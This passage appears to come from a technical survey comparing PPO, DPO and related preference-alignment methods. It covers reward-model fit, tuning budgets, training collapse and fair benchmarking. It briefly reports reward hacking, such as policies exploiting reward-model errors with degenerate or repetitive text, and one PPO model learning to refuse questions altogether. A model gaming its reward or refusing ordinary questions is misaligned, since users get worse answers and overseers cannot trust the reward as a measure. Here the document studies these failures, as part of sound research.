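The reward model must also suit the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes PPO runs with many of the models it ranks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, about level with Tulu 3 8B DPO, an open model trained with DPO, though the best PPO run beat it. But quality fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. A strong reward model can therefore give a weak baseline if it was trained for a different setup.

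### Results of the summarisation reproduction

Huang and colleagues found that results improved with model size. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from their best 6.9B PPO model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Their 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed the 1.3B model that OpenAI released. PPO summaries were longer than SFT summaries, which can sway a judge, but PPO still won when they compared summaries of similar length.

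The reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 62.8% at 1B to 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. These figures are modest partly because the held-out pairs come from 241 different pairings of models, compared with 47 in the training data.

Two of the four 1B runs failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to leave out the spaces between words. These two runs still achieved a higher value of the PPO objective than the others, so the optimiser was working. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, against 73% and 77% for the larger ones, which suggests that the reward caused the failures. Someone who trained only one 1B model could have concluded that PPO works or that it doesn't, depending on which run they happened to get.

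Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order and tested how well the implicit reward predicted human choices. The implicit reward was less accurate than the separate reward model at all three sizes. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that a policy has a harder task than a reward model, but the DPO runs used the reward model's learning rate, which may not suit DPO.

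### Which PPO techniques mattered

Xu and colleagues tested three changes to PPO: advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference policy that is slowly updated towards the policy being trained. They used Llama-2-7B for Anthropic's dialogues and Code Llama 34B for the programming problems in APPS and CodeContest. For dialogue, they report the average score from an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. For code, they report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k generated programs solves. Each row below adds a change to the row above it.

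| | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS interview, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContest, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

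On code, PPO improves or damages the SFT model depending on these choices. They hardly matter on dialogue, where the most basic version of PPO scored 0.706, already far above DPO's 0.611. Better engineering therefore explains very little of PPO's lead on dialogue.

Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the most significant benefit, but on introductory APPS problems advantage normalisation added 20.1 points, compared with 4.2 for the larger batch and 2.1 for the moving reference. The order in which they added these changes may have affected the gains, since they did not test the larger batch without normalisation.

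The type of reward probably explains why code is more sensitive to batch size. A program earned 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. If one program in a hundred passes, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no passing program, which leaves the policy with no example of what works. With a batch of 512, the chance is 0.6%. In dialogue, the reward model gives every response a graded score, so even a small batch contains useful comparisons. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues recommend batches of at least 512 responses.

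With each update, the moving reference shifts slightly towards the current policy, so the penalty no longer measures distance from the SFT model. This is acceptable when comparing whole pipelines, but the reference should stay fixed when comparing optimisation methods, because a moving one gives PPO a different objective from DPO.

### Dialogue

| | Held-out reward | GPT-4: wins–ties–losses against SFT | GPT-4: wins–ties–losses against preferred response in dataset |
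|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.611 | 53–31–16 | 55–21–24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54–33–13 | 55–18–27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58–29–13 | 57–21–22 |

In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Xu and colleagues found that this method closed well over half of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. Two other direct methods, RRHF and PRO, scored 0.523 and 0.529, slightly below the SFT model.

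GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. It preferred PPO on 42 prompts and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO to DPO by 45 to 29, with 26 ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 to 28 with GPT-4 and 38 to 33 with people. PPO led in all four comparisons, but the judges' verdicts support its lead much less firmly than the reward scores do. The OpenAssistant model may also share some preferences with the reward model that PPO trained on.

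The choice of β had a larger effect than all three PPO techniques combined. PPO scored 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 at β = 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. DPO stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 for β from 0.05 to 0.2. The worst PPO setting still beat the best DPO setting, but a study that used β = 0.2 would have reported a lead of about 0.03 instead of 0.11.

Xu and colleagues also trained both methods on only the first set of helpfulness comparisons. PPO fell to 0.602 and DPO to 0.544, so PPO's lead roughly halved. If PPO led mainly because a separate reward model needs less data, its lead should have grown with less data. However, the smaller dataset also lacked all the harmlessness comparisons, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

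### Safety

The SafeRLHF dataset labels each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. One of their starting models was Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The other was the same model fine-tuned further on the safe responses in SafeRLHF. Helpfulness below is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset, and the safety rate is the share of responses that the dataset's official evaluation model classifies as safe.

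| | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety rate | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca SFT model | −4.19 | 55.4% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| SFT model also trained on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Starting from the better-matched SFT model raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points, while PPO's was already close to 100%. PPO led by a wide margin with either SFT model. These are the fairest comparisons in the safety experiments, because both methods start from the same model and use the same preference pairs.

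The main benchmark is less even. It compares PPO, which scored 99.5% on safety and 1.69 on helpfulness, with a DPO model that scored 95.8% and −2.86. That DPO model started from the better-matched SFT model, but its training data excluded every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Removing the pairs with two safe responses badly damaged its helpfulness. With only the pairs of two unsafe responses removed, DPO scored 2.46 on helpfulness, above PPO's benchmark score, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe.

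The full filtering hurt PPO even more. Its helpfulness dropped to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, because it learned to refuse questions altogether. On these pairs DPO did better on helpfulness, harmfulness and safety rate, although it apparently had the advantage of the better-matched starting model. PPO was ahead again when only the pairs of two unsafe responses were removed, with a helpfulness of 5.88 and a safety rate of 92.6%.

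Iterative DPO also had a slightly higher safety rate than PPO, at 99.9% against 99.5% with Llama 2 and 100% against 98.6% with Llama 1. But its responses were much less helpful, scoring −2.96 against 1.69 with Llama 2, so PPO still had the better overall balance.

### Code

On APPS, PPO used test results directly as its reward. For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to label them correct or incorrect. When none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The table gives pass@5 on introductory problems.

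| Code Llama size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

At 7B, PPO did slightly worse than the SFT model it started from, and the same was true on the two harder levels. PPO outperformed SFT at 13B, and by a wider margin at 34B.

On CodeContest, the 34B model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit up to ten of those that passed the public tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. AlphaCode, an earlier 41B system, solved 16.4%.

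DPO's score of zero does not look like a fair measure of the method. After one pass over the data, the model was writing meaningless fragments, which suggests that training failed. DPO's pairs also came from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, while PPO could test every new program it wrote. PPO therefore had more information about the reward, so the algorithm was not the only difference between the two.

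Another experiment suggests that the starting model mattered a great deal. With the 13B model on APPS, DPO averaged 0.24% across the difficulty levels when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% from the SFT model. The same change raised PPO from 13.8% to 15.1%. DPO can therefore appear to fail completely because supervised fine-tuning was skipped.

### Whether DPO received the same care

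Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best, and they tested three values of β on dialogue and APPS. They kept DPO's learning rate at 10⁻⁶, but they report no search over PPO's learning rates either, so the difference in tuning is smaller than it may first appear.

PPO also had the advantage of more training, with 5 passes on dialogue and 16 on code, compared with 2 and 1 for DPO. The PPO checkpoint was the one that did best on validation data, but there is no mention of similar selection for DPO. DPO's code training was shortened because performance was getting worse, a problem that a lower learning rate might have fixed.

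The three PPO techniques also came from a deliberate effort to improve PPO. The closest equivalent for DPO is the advice in Xu and colleagues' slides to fine-tune on the preferred responses first, label data carefully and keep generating new pairs. They applied much of this advice in the safety experiments, where it helped considerably.

These objections weaken the dialogue result least, because PPO led there without the extra techniques and at every β tested. The code results are good evidence that PPO can improve a large model when the reward comes from tests, but weak evidence about how well DPO could perform.

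### Runs that collapse

PPO runs can break down for reasons unrelated to the objective. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a new method with PPO and DPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. On the summaries, PPO could collapse at low numerical precision because the value model failed to fit its targets, so they switched PPO to 32-bit precision (FP32) and kept the other methods in BF16, a 16-bit format.

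On dialogue, Xu, Ye and colleagues found that PPO was highly sensitive to whether the reward model was trained for one, two or three passes over the data. When the reward model overfitted and gave extreme scores, the KL penalty became too weak to matter, and the policy repeated high-scoring tokens. They chose the model from the first pass, which was 72.1% accurate on held-out pairs. They also searched over β and the learning rate, and chose the lowest values they tried, β = 0.05 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so a better setting may lie outside their range.

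Precision can also cause trouble when a system uses one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute updates, as many do. The two should give each token the same probability, but they round numbers differently, so training treats the responses as samples from a policy slightly different from the one that generated them. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced much of this mismatch to BF16. FP16, another 16-bit format, covers a smaller range of values in finer steps. The next number above 1 is about 1.00098 in FP16, compared with about 1.0078 in BF16.

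To test whether this mattered, Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5B model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them, so they set the pass mark at 95% training accuracy. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Switching to FP16 made training stable and raised accuracy to about 99%.

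*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes the explanation. Its FP16 runs collapsed much as the BF16 runs had, and lowering the learning rate on a schedule tied to response length stabilised them. Changing the number format is therefore worth trying, but it may not prevent the collapse.

These two studies did not test PPO on preference data, and the short responses in the standard tasks make this kind of mismatch less dangerous. If rounding shifts each token's log-probability by 0.005 in a random direction, the error for a whole response is about 0.04 at 53 tokens but 0.45 at 8,000. Huang and colleagues trained successfully with BF16 mixed precision. The value model is a separate concern, and *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) also attributes PPO's failures on long chains of reasoning to how that model is trained.

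### Checks for a weak baseline

Hugging Face advises checking during training that the reward minus the KL penalty keeps rising and that the ratio ρ stays near 1. An average ratio of 2 or 0.1 means the updates are too large. These checks can detect a broken optimiser but not a bad reward model, since the two failed 1B summarisation runs reached unusually high values of the objective.

The finished model needs further checks. The cut-offs below are rules of thumb. The divergence cut-off applies to short responses such as Reddit summaries.

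| Measurement | Reasonable baseline | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against its own SFT model | Clearly above 50% | 50% or less |
| Score from a reward model not used in training | Higher than the SFT model's | Falls while the training reward rises |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | Well below 1 nat per token | About 1 nat per token or more |
| Training reward compared with best-of-n from the SFT model | At least level with best-of-16 | Below best-of-4 |

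Comparing the PPO model with the SFT model is the easiest check, and a PPO model that fails it is weak evidence about PPO. For example, the ready-made PPO dialogue model in Rafailov and colleagues' study could not beat its base model. By contrast, when Hugging Face tested its implementation on Reddit summaries with a 1B model, the PPO model had a preference rate of 64.7% and the SFT model 33.0%, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

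The limit on divergence comes from Huang and colleagues' failed runs. For a summary of the maximum 53 tokens, 50 and 85 nats are roughly 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. A high divergence is a good reason to read some of the responses, though it doesn't prove that a run has failed.

Best-of-n is a useful standard because it uses the same reward model and SFT model but needs no reinforcement learning. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. If rewards follow a normal distribution, best-of-4 raises the average reward by about 1.0 standard deviation and best-of-16 by about 1.8. The best possible policy at a divergence of K nats would raise the average by $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is 4.5 at 10 nats. A PPO model that has moved 10 nats and still scores below best-of-16 has therefore gained much less reward than that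 divergence allows.

Comparing PPO with best-of-n also helps to explain why PPO underperforms. If PPO scores lower on the training reward, the optimisation is weak. If it matches best-of-n on that reward but a judge prefers the best-of-n outputs, PPO has probably exploited errors in the reward model, and a smaller KL divergence or a better reward model may help.

By these standards, Xu and colleagues' dialogue baseline looks sound. It beat its SFT model 58 to 13 and raised a held-out reward from 0.532 to 0.718. However, they report neither KL divergence nor a best-of-n result for dialogue, so part of PPO's lead over DPO may come from moving further from the SFT model. Their 7B baseline on APPS fails the first check.

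## Giving both methods the same tuning effort

Even with a sound PPO baseline, a comparison can be unfair if one method had many more tuning runs than the other. Each run needs a learning rate, a β and several other settings, and researchers usually report the best-scoring run. The best score tends to rise with the number of runs, even when all the settings are equally good.

Suppose that DPO and PPO are equally good, that every setting of each has equal merit, and that luck spreads the win rates in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected best score then depends only on the number of runs:

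| Runs tried | 1 | 4 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, in points above the mean | 0 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

A researcher who tries 4 settings for PPO and 25 for DPO should therefore expect DPO to score 2.8 points higher. The highest-scoring run will be a DPO run 86% of the time, because 25 of the 29 runs use DPO.

If a run scored well because the test prompts happened to suit it, its lead will disappear on new prompts. If it scored well because of a lucky random seed, the trained model may really be better, but retraining with the same settings and a different seed usually won't reproduce the improvement. A study should therefore retest the chosen model on new prompts and train again with the chosen settings and new seeds.

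Neither step helps when some settings really are better than others, because the larger search then finds a better one. The gain is real, but the other method might have gained as much from a search of the same size. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that where validation scores predicted test scores, training more models raised the expected test score of the model with the best validation score. Papers usually don't report how many models were trained.

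### Reporting the expected best score

Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report the whole search instead of only its winner. For each number of trials n, they estimate the score that the best of n random settings would reach:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\Big(\hat{P}(V\le v)^n - \hat{P}(V<v)^n\Big)$$

Here $\hat{P}(V\le v)$ is the share of completed runs that scored v or less, and the bracket is the probability that the best of n draws scores exactly v. If four runs had win rates of 50, 54, 56 and 60, the expected best would be 55 for one trial, 57 for two and 58.6 for four. The calculation reuses runs from the search, so it needs no extra training.

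The formula assumes that the settings are drawn independently at random. A grid only approximates this, and a search that uses each result to choose the next setting violates it. The curve also can't show what would happen with more trials than the researcher ran.

Card and colleagues found that which method performs better can depend on the tuning budget. They tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on sentiment classification. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher score with more. They also compared three ways of giving a classifier pretrained information about words. Simple word vectors were best for searches of under two hours, fixed features from a larger model, ELMo, were best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning ELMo was best at ten days.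 An earlier paper had concluded that fixed features beat fine-tuning, but this was true only for searches of about six hours to a day.

The same problem could easily affect DPO and PPO, so a comparison should show both curves and check whether the search was large enough to give a stable answer. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) describes a way to check this. The researchers ran 100 random settings for each of two classifiers, then simulated smaller searches by repeatedly sampling 15 to 30 settings from those results. They counted how often the smaller searches led to the wrong classifier. Anyone with a large set of DPO and PPO runs can do the same.

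The search should use validation prompts, which are set aside for choosing settings, and leave the test prompts unused until the end. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chose settings and checkpoints for both DPO and PPO by their win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. It did not use scores on AlpacaEval, its chat benchmark for testing, to make these choices. Choosing the checkpoint on validation prompts matters as much as choosing the settings on them, because a run with 20 saved checkpoints has 20 chances of a lucky score.

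### Counting the compute

A PPO run takes more compute than an offline DPO run, so giving both methods the same number of runs gives PPO more compute. If a PPO run takes four times as much, the compute for 25 DPO runs is enough for only 6 PPO runs. In the example above, the expected best score would then be 5.9 points above the mean for DPO and 3.8 for PPO, so DPO would lead by 2.1 points through luck alone. An equal-compute comparison can still be valid, but the retests on new prompts and new seeds become more important.

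A full account of tuning effort includes the tokens generated, the queries to the reward model, the GPU-hours and the compute used to train the reward model. Many PPO runs can share one reward model, so the account should list its training compute separately.

The account should also include failed runs. *FSPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning under a budget, compared methods at equal GPU-hours. When it compared the compute needed to reach a target score, it included the runs that never reached the score and reported how much compute they had used. Leaving such runs out understates the compute an unreliable method needs. For example, two of Huang and colleagues' four 1B PPO runs failed, so each usable model at that size took the compute of two runs.

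Equal compute does not guarantee equal tuning either. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares PPO with GRPO and two related methods for training a caregiving agent. Every method used the same number of sampled conversations, about 3.3 hours on 16 GPUs per seed, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. If that rate suits GRPO better than PPO, the comparison favours GRPO despite the equal compute.

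Some studies tune the methods unequally on purpose. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The study tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each of three rejection-sampling experiments, 27 runs in total, but ran GRPO with a single recipe from earlier work. A win for GRPO therefore can't be due to poor tuning of rejection sampling, but a loss could be due to a poor GRPO recipe. A borrowed recipe may also benefit from tuning that someone else did.

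One study comparing GRPO with another method matched the number of sampled responses in two of its three comparisons, at 19,200 per method. In the third, GRPO sampled 19,200 and the other method had 14,016. The study did not match training tokens or optimiser steps, because GRPO learns from failed responses and the other method discards them, and that difference was part of what it was meant to compare. Offline DPO and PPO differ in a similar way, so matching one resource will usually unbalance another.

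Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, offer a good model for reporting this. They compared three online methods that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. XPO is a version of DPO with an added term that encourages exploration. INPO and their own method, DENPO, train a policy to win comparisons against other policies instead of maximising a reward, and DENPO also trains a second policy to supply difficult opponents. The main experiment gave each method the same 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, but the cost of a round varied:

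| | Responses per prompt | Reward-model evaluations per prompt | Tokens | GPU-hours | Optimiser steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 16 | 16 | 100 million | 12.5 | 217 |
| INPO | 8 | 20 | 54 million | 7.2 | 109 |
| DENPO | 8 | 16 | 68 million | 15.9 | 311 |

Which method uses the most compute depends on the measure. XPO generates the most tokens, INPO makes the most reward-model evaluations, and DENPO uses the most GPU time. After three rounds, DENPO led INPO by 58.3% to 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but it had used more than twice as many GPU-hours.

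Nan and colleagues therefore trained INPO for three more rounds in one of the runs, bringing it to 45.9 GPU-hours against DENPO's 47.9. INPO's win rate fell to 45.6%, compared with 57.9% for DENPO. Even INPO's best checkpoint reached only 54.0%, so the extra training time did not close the gap.

Tuning effort was less equal across the methods than compute. INPO and DENPO were each tried with four settings, and XPO with one. INPO did best at the smallest step size tested and DENPO at the largest, so either might improve with values outside the tested range. The comparison at equal GPU-hours also uses only a single training run.

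### A benchmark with the same grid for every algorithm

Spangher applied equal search on a much larger scale, in a benchmark of at least sixteen algorithms. Every run started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained for the task, either summarising Reddit posts or answering Anthropic's dialogue prompts. A reward model of the same size scored the responses in both tasks. A third set of runs instead scored summaries with a simple rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

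Each algorithm had a grid of 27 combinations, with three values for each of three settings. Two settings had the same values for every algorithm: a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, and a KL weight of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. The third setting depended on the algorithm, and Spangher consulted the inventors of the methods about the choices. The study used over 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The stated grids account for fewer than 1,500 of those runs, so the search was larger than described.

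A 7B Gemma model then judged responses to 200 prompts against those of the SFT model. The nine algorithms with the highest average win rates were:

| | Summarisation | Dialogue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% | 71.5% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% | 65.5% |
| Rejection sampling optimisation | 61% | 66% | 63.5% |
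| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% | 63% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% | 60% |
| Direct reward optimisation | 61% | 58% | 59.5% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% | 58.5% |

The other nine had averages ranging from 58% for KTO down to 38.5% for deep Q-networks, an older reinforcement learning method. The second REINFORCE variant subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to reduce noise. Best-of-n cloning trains the model to imitate the best of n samples, so the model doesn't need to generate several responses after training.

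These figures support only part of Spangher's list of consistent leaders. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE did well on both tasks. IPO did well on summaries but was almost level with the SFT model on dialogue, and slightly below it, at 48%, with a 2B judge. PPO beat both IPO and best-of-n cloning on dialogue. With only 200 prompts per comparison, the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

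The DPO result needs care because Spangher used an online version, so its 69% can't tell us how ordinary offline DPO would have done.

The searches may also not have tried low enough learning rates. Of the 48 best rates that Spangher lists, 33 are 10⁻⁷, the lowest value on the grid. An even lower rate might work better, and the algorithms that would gain most from it are at a disadvantage. Another nine are 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't on the stated grid, so some algorithms evidently had a finer search than the description suggests.

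The grid for DPO's own parameter was 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and 0 worked best on both summarisation tasks. In the standard DPO loss, setting β to 0 fixes the loss at log 2 whatever the policy does, so the model would learn nothing. The parameter must therefore mean something else here, perhaps the weight of an additional penalty, and a reader can't reproduce the result by setting β to 0 in ordinary DPO code.

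For PPO, the third setting was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. The grid left out the batch size, the clipping range and the training of the value model, although PPO depends on such choices. Trying 27 combinations for every algorithm gives them equal budgets, but it covers much less of what matters in PPO than in a simpler method. Spangher suggests that PPO's clipping, a KL penalty and a low learning rate may together restrict the policy too much. That is plausible, but testing it would require runs that loosen each of them separately.

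Spangher also filtered the runs by ROUGE and reward before calculating win rates. This filter could reject a policy that writes good summaries in different words from the reference, and pass one that exploits the reward model. Some policies did exploit it, earning high rewards after collapsing into repetitive text. One printed example of bad output repeats the fragment "increa" over and over. The filter therefore did not always select the run that the judge would have rated highest.

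Spangher acknowledges several of these limits: faulty reward models, small policies, a search that covered few of the possible settings, and the chance that focusing on a single algorithm would give better results than a broad survey. The last matters most for PPO. The benchmark is useful evidence of what a team can expect from a modest, uniform search with 2B models, but much weaker evidence of how good PPO can be.

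### What remains after tuning β and the learning rate

A more thorough hyperparameter search can make differences between methods disappear. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight offline direct methods after tuning β and the learning rate for each. This took 651 GPU-days, or several hundred runs at one to two GPU-days each.

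Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in one stage and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them a separate SFT stage and a β, so that all eight methods had the same stages and kinds of settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ORPO had looked much worse than DPO mainly because its supervised training took place alongside preference training instead of before it.

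The effect of β was even larger on Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B. Gorbatovski and colleagues first tuned the learning rate with β fixed at 1, then searched β as well. The second search raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points, to 90.2%, and ASFT's by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. This cut the gap between them from about 39 points to 3, so almost all of the difference at a β of 1 was due to tuning. All eight methods ended between 87.2% and 92.6%, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model.

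One difference remained on harder tasks, between methods with a pairwise loss and methods with a pointwise loss. Four of the methods use a pairwise loss, which depends on the gap between the scores of the two responses. The other four use a pointwise loss, which separately pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after training on UltraFeedback. The last column is the average of each method's three best settings.

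| | Loss | Settings in the stated search | Best | Average of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 24 | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 18 | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 7 | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 18 | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 36 | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 24 | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28 | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 24 | 20.8% | 20.3% |

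The pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones. The number of settings tried can't explain this gap, because the pointwise methods were tuned over at least as many. SimPO beat all of them with only seven settings.

However, the ranking among the pairwise methods means little. ORPO has the best single score but the lowest average over its top three settings, so its first place depends on one unusually good run. The methods score within 1.5 points of one another, a small difference compared with the gains from tuning.

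At 3B, the pairwise lead on the same benchmark shrank to 0.5 points. It was clear again with Mistral 7B, and with Qwen 2.5 14B in maths, where answers can be checked without a judge. The 14B model solved an average of 31.5% to 32.8% of the maths problems with the pairwise methods and 30.8% to 31.0% with the pointwise methods. With the 7B version of Qwen, the two groups' scores overlapped.

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that the difference arises because a pointwise loss also rewards a model for shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt, which uses up capacity without improving their order. A very large model has capacity to spare, and a very small one would gain little even if it kept that capacity, so the difference should appear mainly in mid-sized models. They reproduced the pattern with tiny artificial networks, where the gap was clearest at three hidden units and vanished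 above four. This gives the explanation some support, but the experiments on real models covered too few model sizes to confirm it.

The search had weaknesses. For the 8B model, five of the eight best learning rates were at an edge of the range. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, 10⁻⁶, while NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero did best at the lowest, 3 × 10⁻⁷. A lower rate might have helped those three and narrowed the pairwise methods' lead. Gorbatovski and colleagues also appear to have chosen the settings by their scores on AlpacaEval 2 itself, so the best scores are probably a little too high.

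They did not train any PPO models, but their results still help in designing a comparison between PPO and direct methods. On tasks like these, any well-tuned pairwise method can reasonably represent the direct methods, so tuning one carefully would be more useful than adding three more.

### Easy to tune, or better once tuned

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as performing well with almost no tuning. That claim is largely fair in comparison with PPO, since offline DPO has fewer settings to get wrong and each training run takes less compute.

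One standard setting may not work everywhere. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, DPO's best β was 0.05 for Reddit summaries, 0.01 for the 3B model on UltraFeedback, 0.003 for the 8B model and 0.1 for maths with Qwen 7B. The common default of 0.1 is more than 30 times the best value for the 8B model. The best learning rate did not carry over between models either. They skipped 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO on Llama because lower rates were doing worse, but it was the best rate on Mistral.

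The best β also depends on how much the responses in each preference pair differ in quality. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, cite earlier DPO results in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs with a small difference, but raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with a large one. The default of 0.1 was therefore the best tested value for small-difference pairs but worked very poorly for large-difference pairs.

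Simpler losses can be just as sensitive to tuning. Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO and varied γ, the margin by which the preferred response must score higher. On pairs with a small difference in quality, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. The same change made little difference on the other pairs. Fan and colleagues were arguing for a new method that needs less tuning, so they had reason to look for difficult examples, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss.

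Gorbatovski and colleagues found that quality varied with the ratio of the learning rate to β in much the same way for the 3B and 8B Llama models. A researcher may therefore be able to save compute by finding a promising range on the small model and then trying a few values on the large one. The best ratio for DPO was still about three times as high for the 8B model, so the large model needs some search of its own.

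Ease of tuning is an advantage for a team that can do only a few runs, but it is separate from the best score a method can reach. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, PPO scored higher than DPO even though DPO was much less sensitive to β.

Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials can show that one method leads with little tuning and the other with more. Suppose that DPO's settings average a win rate of 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point, that PPO's average 56% with a standard deviation of 4, and that these spreads reflect real differences between settings. With one trial each, DPO leads by 4 points. PPO catches up at seven trials, and at 25 it leads by 63.9% to 62.0%. If each PPO run takes as much compute as four DPO runs, PPO needs about 11 runs to move ahead at equal compute, compared with 44 for DPO. DPO is therefore the better choice for a team with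 enough compute for ten DPO runs, and PPO for a team with enough for several hundred.

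## Controlled sentiment generation and the trade-off between reward and divergence

DPO's clearest published win over PPO came on the film-review task, where researchers know the true reward and need no judge.

### The 2023 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews. The resulting SFT model served as the reference policy and generated the completions for 150,000 preference pairs, six for each of 25,000 review openings. DPO trained on these pairs, PPO used a reward model fitted to them, and PPO-GT used the sentiment classifier's score directly. Every 100 training steps, they measured each policy's average classifier score and average KL divergence from the SFT model on test prompts.

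The experiment used DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. One version of PPO-GT used an open library's default settings. The other used normalised rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024, as did PPO with the learned reward. The comparison also included fine-tuning on the preferred completions alone and unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred completions and lowers that of the others without DPO's weighting. There were 22 runs, which is consistent with four each for DPO, unlikelihood training and the three versions of PPO, plus two for fine-tuning.

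DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with PPO-GT. Rafailov and colleagues call its frontier "by far the most efficient", but they show the result only as a plot and give no numbers for the size of the lead.

It is unclear how the SFT model was fine-tuned, because the main text describes training until convergence while the appendix describes one pass over a subset of the reviews. Anyone repeating the experiment should report how positive the SFT model's own completions are, because that affects how much divergence the task requires.

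### Why reward is plotted against divergence

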